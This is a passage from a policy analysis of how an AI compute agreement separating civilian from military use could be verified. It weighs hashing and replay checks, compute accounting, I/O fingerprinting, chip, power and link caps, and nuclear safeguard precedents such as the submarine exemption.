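The easiest rule to write is a list of permitted customers. The site may serve the hospitals, retailers and software firms on the list, but no defense or intelligence bodies. Inspectors can compare customer accounts with contracts and payments. A defense ministry can still buy through a reseller. An army can also use a product made by a software firm on the list, and its requests then arrive under the firm's name.

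An agreed list of models is easier to enforce. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an undated working draft, describes checking whether a model is on such a list as an unambiguous task. But the list does little to exclude an army, because a listed model may meet its needs.

Baker and colleagues treat limits on frontier models specialized for military purposes as rules on data. For example, an agreement could restrict training on weapons data, and software could search the training set for it. They warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. A model that finds vehicles in drone footage needs far less computing than their methods are meant to catch. The rule might stop an army from training a very large model on weapons data at a civilian site, but might not prevent it from training a small targeting model. It also would not prevent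 an army from using an unmodified civilian model to summarize its files.

A rule on how models may be used comes closest to what the rival cares about, but it is also the hardest to test. The working draft treats using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, harder than secret training or running a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only required a company to run a certain job, inspectors would just need proof that the job ran. To verify a ban on military work, they have to account for everything on the site. A list of permitted work is a better basis for this than a list of forbidden work, because any unlisted job breaks the rule, whether or not anyone can tell what it was for. The most workable version is probably a short list of permitted customers and models, combined with a record of all the work. A listed customer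 could still secretly do work for an army, and inspectors could detect this only by examining the customer's requests.

### From declaration to a yes or no

The procedure relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. In the working draft's design, a check would go roughly like this:

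1. The owner declares which models the site runs, for which customers and on which machines.
2. Devices on the network cables, called network taps, copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic itself. This seals the record, because the owner can't later replace an army's request with a retailer's without changing the hash.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the owner to produce the data behind them.
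4. The data goes into a guarded room inside the data center, with no connection to outside networks. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, re-run the computation to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer, and screen the content for forbidden uses.
5. A result leaves the room in a format both sides agreed in advance. It can be as little as a yes or no, perhaps with the hashes of any suspicious records.

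Each side will suspect the other's computers, so the room would hold at least three separate clusters from different suppliers, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters would do the same work, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed.

If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If an answer can't be reproduced, the cause could be either a false declaration or a technical fault. Disagreement between the clusters also starts an investigation. A malicious machine could give wrong answers on purpose and use the resulting disagreements to leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

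Nuclear arms control has a precedent for such rooms. The working draft mentions two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyze radiation from a nuclear warhead without showing inspectors the measurements. CIVET's electronics release only a go or no-go answer. But according to the draft, after three decades researchers still have not built electronics that both sides trust, except for very simple circuits. The draft's own design therefore has rival machines check each other.

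Warheads are also easier to identify than military computing because the radiation comes from the warhead itself, whereas a request to count trucks can look the same whether it comes from a retailer or an army.

The design was still at the planning stage when its author circulated the draft for criticism. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The design uses three clusters in a guarded room to try to avoid needing a single machine that everyone trusts.

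### What re-running a job can prove

The verifier can check a declared training run by choosing two neighboring checkpoints and repeating the training between them. It can check inference by repeating a random sample of requests. The results should match, but they can differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

Baker and colleagues list ways to make inference exactly repeatable, such as recording the random numbers used, keeping the same requests grouped together and using whole-number arithmetic. The working draft claims that logging the hardware, software and grouping of requests is enough, and that this doesn't slow the original job. It demonstrates exact replay on a model with 4 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model.

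Re-running a job can't easily reveal how many times it originally ran. Suppose a company declares that it analyzed the same archive of documents twice, when it did so once and let an army use the remaining computing time. The verifier re-runs a sample from each declared analysis, and the results match both times. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and limiting them. They consider it harder to counter an owner who pads a declared program with calculations that were never carried out.

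Even a perfect match proves only that the declared model gave the recorded answer, not who will use it.

### Making the chips add up

Re-running checks the work the owner has declared. Compute accounting is meant to show that there was no other work, by comparing how much computing the accelerators could have done with how much the owner has declared. If the two amounts nearly match, the accelerators had too little capacity left for a large secret job.

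Checking is difficult because the same chip can do very different amounts of useful work in an hour. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical speed, depending on the job, hardware and software. They describe three ways for a verifier to deal with this. It can assume that the owner ran each declared job about as efficiently as anyone could, and count how many chip-hours are left over. It can estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. Or it can compare each chip's pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job.

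A small error in the assumed efficiency frees a surprising number of chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and declares a training run that would occupy all of them for a month at 40 percent of peak speed. If the owner's engineers have secretly reached 44 percent, the same run needs only:

100,000 × 40 ÷ 44 ≈ 91,000 accelerators

The other 9,000 are free for a month, and the declared run is still genuine. The trick might show up in power patterns if the improved software changes them. But an owner might find a way to shorten a job while keeping its expected power pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how practical that would be.

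An honest owner can also fail the check if its engineers are mediocre, because it then gets less out of its chips than the verifier assumes and appears to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an owner improve its software, although it would be strange to help a rival in this way.

### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

A secret military job is of little use unless its results leave the computing cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes recording all data that crosses the cluster's boundary, using a device called a Secure Gateway Device.

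The device calculates hashes of the traffic for later challenges, as in the procedure above, and removes places where the owner could hide a message. Every packet of internet traffic begins with a header containing some arbitrary numbers, which the owner could use as a code. The device overwrites them with random numbers that the prover's and verifier's equipment generate together. Each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can choose the result. The owner could also encode a message in the timing of packets, so the device holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

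The verifier's equipment sits on the owner's network, which an owner would not normally accept. Here, an optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else has been sent. The splitter is made of fused glass and contains no chip that could be compromised.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still leak. If the owner fakes hardware failures and uses the moment at which an answer breaks off as a code, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could send about 1,000 bits a day, roughly a text message. The model's own answers are a much bigger problem. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and if re-running can't reproduce its choices exactly, the owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens per accelerator per second, this comes to:

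200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, and far more than military inference would need. At 4 bytes per token, the 894 million tokens a day of the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" would have filled less than 1 percent of the hidden channel, even if every token had been output. The channel's estimated capacity is a worst case, which assumes that the whole cluster serves customers at full speed and the owner controls every answer. Exact replay could close most of the channel, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's answers repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

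The design had not been fully validated in hardware when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues tested it in a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at the higher speed. Finding out whether the complete design works would probably be fairly inexpensive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly cheap parts.

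The device only makes secret results hard to get out of the facility. It doesn't stop a secret job from running or limit messages hidden in what customers send in. The scheme also fails if there is another way out, such as a concealed radio, so it depends on guards and inspections. An army with an account at a listed company doesn't need a hidden channel, because its requests and answers cross the boundary openly and the device records them like any other traffic.

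### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, including network taps. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance by itself, and using several together would make cheating riskier. The last column of the table covers a small deployment of a frontier model, the kind of job an army would most likely want to hide.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Could it reveal a small deployment? |
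|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | The accelerator signs a record of what it ran | Early versions exist, but determined states could probably defeat them | Perhaps |
| Network taps | Devices copy or sample data passing between machines | Parts exist; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Perhaps |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Needs research, production and trusted computers for the analysis | Unlikely; it fits within the margin of error |
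| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon | Unlikely; too few people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Already in use for other agreements | Unlikely to be reliable |

On-chip features would give the clearest view, because the chip itself records the code and data. Secure boot, for example, is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using them to run safety tests on a model confidentially. The result is useful, but all three parties wanted the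 test to succeed, so it doesn't show whether the features would withstand a hostile state with access to the chips.

This technology has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a verifier may have to rely on the chips that already exist.

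Taps inside the cluster, between servers or individual chips, would reveal much more than taps at its boundary, but they would also have to handle far more data. Storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive at each tap every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the devices would have to record samples or analyze the data as it passes. Nobody yet knows how to work out from those samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

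The layers that rely on people are the only ones that governments could set up quickly. In one proposal, the prover regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits last equally long, so visiting doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Inside, each employee reads the company's declarations about her own work on a supervised computer and can report anything false. This method is promising for frontier training runs because many people work on them and could report a false declaration; Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors. The method is less promising when an army runs a finished model on a few servers, because that takes only a handful of loyal people.

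### How many records to check

Random checks can be very effective if the examiners recognize a violation when they see one. Treat each request and its answer as a record, and suppose that 0.1 percent of a site's records are military. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − share of military records × chance of recognizing one)^number of checks

If 0.1 percent of records are military and the examiners never miss one, 3,000 checks find at least one with 95 percent probability. The same 3,000 checks work whether the site has a million records or a trillion. Cankaya and colleagues similarly calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks find at least one with 96 percent probability.

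A computer can recognize a false record because it doesn't match its hash or can't be reproduced, but a military record may be entirely genuine and pass both tests. If examiners recognize only one military record in ten, they need about 30,000 checks for the same 95 percent chance of finding one. They need more if the military share is smaller. At a site the size of New Carlisle, which has 700,000 H100-equivalents, a hundred accelerators are about one in 7,000. If records are spread evenly over the chips, examiners who recognize every military record they check would need about 21,000 checks, and those who recognize one in ten would need 210,000.

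Computers could probably handle the number of jobs. The working draft describes software that would screen millions a day, using AI "inspector agents" to judge what each was for. In one demonstration it cites, a version of Claude used measurements from chips to judge whether they were training or serving a model. It is harder to judge whether a job that counts trucks will lead to an air strike.

False alarms are a more serious problem than the number of checks. Suppose the software wrongly flags one civilian record in 1,000. In 30,000 checks, it would flag about 3 military records and 30 civilian ones. For a completely civilian site to finish with no flags 95 percent of the time, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one record in 600,000. The parties could instead allow some flags, but a careful cheater could then try to stay below that limit.

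The calculation also assumes that each military record has an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, but an army can choose which records it sends. It could strip the location from every photograph, remove military terms from documents and run any revealing questions on its own machines. If examiners can't recognize any of the records it does send, they won't find military work even in a million checks.

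Sampling each customer's records separately would help. If every record in an account is military and examiners recognize one in ten of them, checking 29 records gives a 95 percent chance of recognizing at least one. This is practical for a site with a few hundred business customers but unworkable for a public chatbot with millions of users, many of whom send fewer than 29 requests.

When something looks wrong, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious customer or machines, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner shut down some of its clusters during the investigation. Meeting that demand over a false alarm would be very expensive for a site that serves hospitals and banks.

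### What fits in the last one percent

Even if compute accounting became accurate to 1 percent, the work of 1,000 accelerators could go unexplained at a site of 100,000. That accuracy is optimistic, given how much the efficiency of a training run can vary.

A thousand unexplained H100s would provide very little computing power for a secret frontier training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about 40 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. They could, however, do a great deal of military inference. The Pentagon's "agentic workflows" needed about a hundred H100s by the earlier estimate, so the unexplained chips could handle ten times that workload. At the 2,000 tokens per accelerator per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, they could produce more than 170 billion tokens a day.

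| Accuracy of the accounting | Accelerators unexplained | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run | Compared with the Pentagon estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10,000 | about 4 years | 100 times |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | about 40 years | 10 times |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | about 400 years | the same |

Compute accounting with an error of 10 percent could therefore rule out a second training run the size of Grok 4's within a few months, but even an error of 0.1 percent would leave room for a wartime army's daily use of language models. A cooperative owner may eventually be able to prove that a site is not secretly training a frontier model, but the same methods can't show that the site does no military work.

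Inspectors can check most reliably for a large, undeclared training run, but a civilian site is usually allowed to train frontier models. To verify separation, they must rule out a small service for an army, which is harder to detect. Better instruments would help them find hidden jobs, but not identify an army's requests sent openly through a civilian account.

The gap matters most for work such as missile warning. An attack on a site doing this work could escalate into a wider war, and the work might use even less computing.

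### Other people's secrets

Each of these checks requires somebody to keep a record of what customers asked. The obstacle is that these records are dangerous to have. They may include medical files, legal advice and details of unreleased products, and some customers pay for a promise that the AI company will store nothing. Storage itself is inexpensive, and Baker and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model.

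Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the danger, but most of them make military work easier to hide. The owner could delete records after a few days, but the working draft relies on keeping old records so that cheaters have to fear being caught later by software that doesn't exist yet. Large customers could store their own data and hand it over when challenged, but this would give an army's front company control of the evidence. Customers with little data could be exempt and just declare that they comply. This is reasonable for catching computing on the scale of thousands of chips, but a military targeting staff could easily qualify as a small customer.

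Re-running a request also puts the model weights at risk of theft. The examination room needs a working copy of the model, perhaps the most valuable thing the developer owns, next to computers that a rival supplied. Putting a room inside every data center avoids moving the weights but creates more rooms to guard. According to the working draft, a mistake that exposes the weights is much more serious than one that lets the owner communicate with its own machines, because stolen weights can't be recovered.

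The two sides also want opposite things from the test. An army can avoid the verifier's list of suspicious terms if the owner can read it, but if the list is secret, the verifier might be using the test to collect trade secrets. Limiting the result to a yes or no lets the verifier steal very little, but it gives an innocent owner no way to answer a false accusation, except perhaps by showing a customer's file to a foreign government.

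Cryptography may eventually make the room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a model produced an answer without revealing the weights or the request. The working draft describes an experiment in which a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take the chip four weeks, which is feasible for a model that small. Frontier models are many times larger, and the proof covers only the arithmetic. The owner would also have to prove that a screening program had examined the request, and that program would still have to be able to detect military requests.

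A site that only trains its owner's model avoids much of this. It has no customer requests to keep private, and serving any outsider breaks the rule, so examiners don't have to guess what the outsider's work is for. Outgoing traffic can be small, but even the earlier limit of about 4 gigabytes a day would let out as much text as the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" used in a day. The developer would still have to let examiners test its weights and training data. It would also have to serve its customers from another site, and those customers could include an army.

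## Limiting what an exempt military facility can train

Once the military has moved out of a civilian data center, inspectors can examine that site more easily. But the military then needs its own facility, and it will probably keep foreign inspectors out. From outside, a rival couldn't tell whether this exempt facility held a few servers that answer officers' questions or a frontier training run.

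A worrying site needn't be very large. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

That is more than the 2.1 × 10^25 operations Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 and almost equals the total for Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so this site would need about 12 megawatts, less than half the power of the El Capitan supercomputer. The table extends the calculation to a full year and to sites of other sizes.

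| H100s on site | Power | Operations in a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^24 | a thirtieth of Llama 3.1 405B |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^25 | over half of GPT-4 |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^26 | most of Claude Opus 4 |
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 1.3 × 10^27 | slightly more than Claude Mythos |

GPT-4 dates from 2023. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's 2025 training run, so it couldn't keep up with the frontier today.

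### Why a fixed cap allows more each year

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, a model as capable as Grok 4 would take a twenty-seventh of the original computing, or about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The 10,000 chips could then train it in under eight weeks.

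The estimate dates from 2024, and a military laboratory wouldn't automatically know a company's unpublished methods. The same improvements would also help the large civilian sites, so the exempt site would still be years behind them. That lag should reassure a rival that mainly fears falling behind, but it would do little to reassure one that fears a particular ability, such as breaking into its command networks, because that ability would still be dangerous even if others had better models.

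A state can also connect several sites. If distance reduced their efficiency by an illustrative 30 percent, five exempt sites with 10,000 accelerators each could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, though over very fast links. Harack and colleagues, who plan for the worst on both trends, conclude that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. A cap on exempt computing should therefore apply to all of a state's exempt sites together, because a state could get around a per-site cap by building more sites.

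### Counting chips at the gate

Inspectors can limit what enters a building without knowing what happens inside. In the notes to their draft treaty on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues describe a precedent, the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors continuously watched the perimeter and gates of former missile plants. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but couldn't enter the plants.

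At an exempt data center, inspectors would mainly check what goes in. An accelerator fits in a briefcase, so it is much easier to smuggle than a missile. But someone carrying in ten a day would need nearly three years to collect 10,000, and would also have to bring in the servers, cables and cooling equipment to run them.

The gate count records only changes, so inspectors also need to know how many chips were inside at the start. They could count them in a new building before any secret equipment arrives. At an old site, they would have to get inside once or accept the state's declaration. They would also need a rule for broken chips, or a state could report working chips as broken, import replacements and keep using the originals. The draft treaty counts every chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

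Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares such a count with the itemized lists of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In her version, data centers would confidentially report their chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand the reports. That obstacle seems smaller for two governments that have already agreed to exchange lists.

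Choosing how many chips to allow is harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. About 80 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could exceed that within a year, as could about 30 using faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent. By the earlier estimate, the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" during the war with Iran needed about a hundred. A cap low enough to enforce the draft's limit would therefore leave too few chips for even that one use of language models. A cap of 10,000 would leave plenty for such work and would limit the state each year to about a quarter of the computation used to train Grok 4. The cap would have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, since newer chips are faster, and the parties would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

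### Capping power

A meter on the power line is even less intrusive. The parties could agree on a maximum supply, install a transformer that can't deliver more, and let inspectors read the meter from outside the fence. Unlike a gate count, the limit would also apply to smuggled chips.

But military bases often have their own generators, and some armed forces have much larger power sources. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would have to make sure that none of these sources supplied the building.

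Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, a fixed power cap would allow nearly five times as much progress toward a given ability each year as the year before. To offset these gains, the parties would have to cut the cap by almost 80 percent a year, and no military would plan a building around a cap that shrank so fast.

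A power limit would also have to allow for other computing. A weapons laboratory would insist on enough power for its simulations, and El Capitan draws 30 megawatts. If the laboratory replaced El Capitan with AI servers that drew the same power, it could run about 25,000 H100s and complete 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A power limit is probably more useful as a check on the number of accelerators counted at the gate. If inspectors have admitted 1,000 accelerators and the building draws 12 megawatts, they should ask what other equipment is inside.

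### Links too slow for training

Chip and power caps restrict everything the army does. A limit on the links between chips is more selective, because training a large model requires far more communication than running one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes the following arrangement, using figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B:

1. The owner divides its accelerators into pods of 128. Inside a pod, they exchange data at full speed, 400 gigabits per second or more. Meta mostly used 128 H100s for each copy of the model during training, and a group that size can also run a large model efficiently.
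2. Special network equipment limits traffic between each pod and the outside to 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes, in each direction.
3. A pod that answers text requests stays within the limit. At the speeds Meta reported, 128 accelerators could read about 40,000 tokens a second, which takes 85 kilobytes.
4. A pod that takes part in a training run does not. Every 6.2 seconds it would have to send out 810 gigabytes of corrections and receive the same amount back. That is 131 gigabytes per second, about a million times the limit.
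5. Inspectors check the cables and switches during random visits and watch them by camera in between. They don't need to see the code, the weights or the data.

The limit is low enough to account for training methods that need less communication. Developers can let each pod train alone for many steps before it exchanges corrections, and they can compress what it sends. Even if each method cut the traffic a hundredfold, a pod would need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 100 times the limit, so a three-month run would take more than 25 years.

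This margin depends on a rough guess. The experiments behind the first hundredfold saving used models with 150 million and 1.1 billion weights, and the larger one did worse when pods exchanged corrections every 500 steps than when they did so every 125. The second saving comes from fine-tuning. The paper notes that multiplying the two is imprecise, and its evidence ends in 2024. If each method improved by a factor of ten, a pod would need only 131 kilobytes per second, and the limit would hardly slow training.

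A cheater could also split the model by layers, with each pod holding a few layers and passing its intermediate results to the next pod. Even if the cheater compressed those results a hundredfold, the limit would allow only about 1,250 tokens per second, whereas Meta's run processed about 2.6 million per second. The method looks unworkable for a frontier run unless somebody designs a model whose layers exchange far less data.

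### What the slow links still let through

At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposal therefore includes a physical switch that briefly restores the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading takes 16 seconds, which is also long enough for the pod to send a full set of corrections. Exchanging corrections once every two days would probably be too infrequent for training, since a pod would take about 28,000 steps between exchanges. If the fast link stayed on for hours, the pods could do a good deal of ordinary training.

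A five-megabyte satellite image would take 40 seconds to enter the pod, so an intelligence agency couldn't analyze many. The parties could set separate speed limits for each direction, so that data enters fast enough for images but leaves only fast enough for text. The slow exit would still obstruct a training run, because a pod taking part in one must send corrections as well as receive them.

The limit still allows work that fits inside one pod, such as fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on intelligence reports. An army would welcome this, and a treaty that restricts only frontier runs could permit it, since a single pod would need about 13 years to match the total compute used to train GPT-4.

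Post-training is a bigger concern because much of it is now inference. Dozens of pods could generate practice answers and send them over slow links to a single pod that trains on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that the limit may fail if generating data comes to use most of the compute in training, and that risk seems more serious now.

The plan also requires more access than an exempt facility normally allows. Cameras have to show the cables between pods, and inspectors have to rule out hidden radios, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's could let a pod join a training run. The paper suggests putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. At a military site, the enclosures could also hide the computers, so inspectors would see only locked boxes with one cable leaving each. Some armed forces might accept enclosures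 in a new building, but few would let a rival install them around computers already in use.

The owner could also undo these limits quickly by expelling the inspectors and reconnecting the fast cables. How much it could then train depends on how many chips it has, so slow links work best with a chip cap. For example, an exempt site with ten pods could support ten or so wartime workloads like the Pentagon's, but even after rewiring, its 1,280 H100s would need over a year of training to match GPT-4.

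### The submarine exemption in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with closed military activities since the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons, but not from using uranium for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Governments negotiating the standard inspection agreement in the IAEA's Committee 22 had to decide what inspectors would do about such uranium, according to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research center on disarmament.

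Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, covers states that want to take uranium out of inspection for a military use. The state must tell the agency, confirm that the use breaks no promise to keep the material peaceful, and promise not to make explosives from the uranium while it is exempt. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. In return, the agency may not ask for secret information about the military activity or make the activity subject to its approval.

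The exemption covers uranium only while it is in military use. Inspections resume as soon as it returns to a peaceful activity (Carlson, 2021).

No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are negotiating with the agency. Australia's case is the best known because Britain and the United States are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the 2021 AUKUS pact. Britain's Foreign Office, speaking for all three governments, argued in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers of fuel for them at any enrichment level. It promised that Australia's arrangement would let the agency keep meeting its technical objectives and would go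 to the agency's Board of Governors for consideration.

Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. His main concern is continuity of knowledge. Inspectors who have tracked a batch of uranium since it entered the country can no longer track it once it goes into a submarine, and a state could divert some of it during that time. The paragraph covers even weapon-grade fuel, but South Korea's plan reduces the danger because it would use uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent.

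China and the United States disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. In April 2025, China held a workshop on AUKUS and safeguards that drew representatives of 33 member states, according to an IAEA circular. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that in November 2026 China's ambassador said the board and all member states should settle how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, and the United States replied that the agency has the authority to negotiate. An AI agreement with a vague military exemption would invite the same dispute.

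It would also invite others to claim the exemption. Iran says it needs its enriched uranium, including material at 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). A state with 100,000 accelerators in an exempt building could just as easily say it needs them for logistics.

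### India's list of civilian reactors

India's separation plan of 2006 is closer to the proposal for AI, because it sorted whole facilities into civilian and military. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Under a nuclear deal with the United States, it offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent international inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under inspection or due for it because they had foreign suppliers. The other eight power reactors stayed outside inspection, as did the fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian.

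Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. Critics replied that the plan did not limit the part inspectors wouldn't see. India was short of uranium, and once it could import fuel for the inspected reactors, it could save its own uranium for the eight uninspected ones and for weapons. The military program could therefore grow even if inspectors found no violations at any civilian reactor.

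The two nuclear cases rely on different kinds of inspection. An IAEA paper explains that older safeguards agreements, such as India's, cover only specified facilities or materials, whereas INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear material throughout the fuel cycle. Any AI agreement that opens only a list of civilian data centers to inspection has the same limited coverage as the older agreements.

The critics' objection applies almost unchanged to such an agreement. A state that buys 100,000 new accelerators for an inspected civilian site can move 100,000 older ones to an exempt site, and inspectors at the civilian site would find nothing wrong. An AI agreement therefore needs something like the reporting rule in paragraph 14, so that a rival at least knows how many accelerators are exempt from inspection and what type they are.

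### Uranium can be weighed

Inspectors can weigh uranium before it goes into a submarine and measure the spent fuel years later. If the state has taken some for a bomb, the amounts shouldn't match. Under INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports how much of the material under inspection is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

Counting chips would not reveal a secret training run. Suppose a state declares 10,000 accelerators for military inference but spends 100 days training a model on them. When inspectors return, all 10,000 are still in their racks, and an officer can carry the new weights out on a drive. Compute accounting might detect the run at an open site, but it requires records that an exempt site won't share.

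A state can also switch accelerators from inference to training faster than it can turn submarine fuel into a bomb. The switch can take only hours if the links between the accelerators are fast enough. To use submarine fuel, the state has to remove it from a reactor, or keep it out of the reactor in the first place, and then process it.

The closest measure of how much an exempt facility could train is its computing capacity, which is the number of accelerators multiplied by their speed and the time available. A verifier that can't look inside has to assume that the state uses all of this capacity for training. That is unfair to a military that only wants a reliable chatbot, but any more generous assumption would require trusting the state. The verifier could assume somewhat less if the links between accelerators are slow, because part of the capacity would then be hard to use for a large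 training run.

### Undeclared sites and chip tracking

Limits on exempt sites matter little if a state can build a secret site. Satellites can find giant campuses, but a site with 5,000 H100s could pass for an ordinary data center. Those chips use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 existing data centers have more than 10 megawatts available, which is enough to run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding buildings.

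The concentrated supply chain makes it easier to track new AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, that two or three companies dominate the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for the most advanced chips. Under Article VI of their draft treaty, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed at a declared site. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry will make monitoring harder because inspectors will have more factories to watch.

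Article V covers chips that have already left the factory. It would require a state to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would be affected. The state would have 120 days to find and gather its chips and submit a register of their locations, types and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large commercial data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely.

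The threshold is low enough to make secret training difficult. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, even under optimistic assumptions. They also have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, which at about 16 bytes per weight is enough to fully train a model with 80 billion weights, a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A state could try to link hundreds of such clusters over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors might struggle to notice it.

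Smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For those, the draft relies on sales records, domestic police, interviews and whistleblowers. These methods work well against a company that hides chips from its government but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, much less well when the government itself is hiding them.

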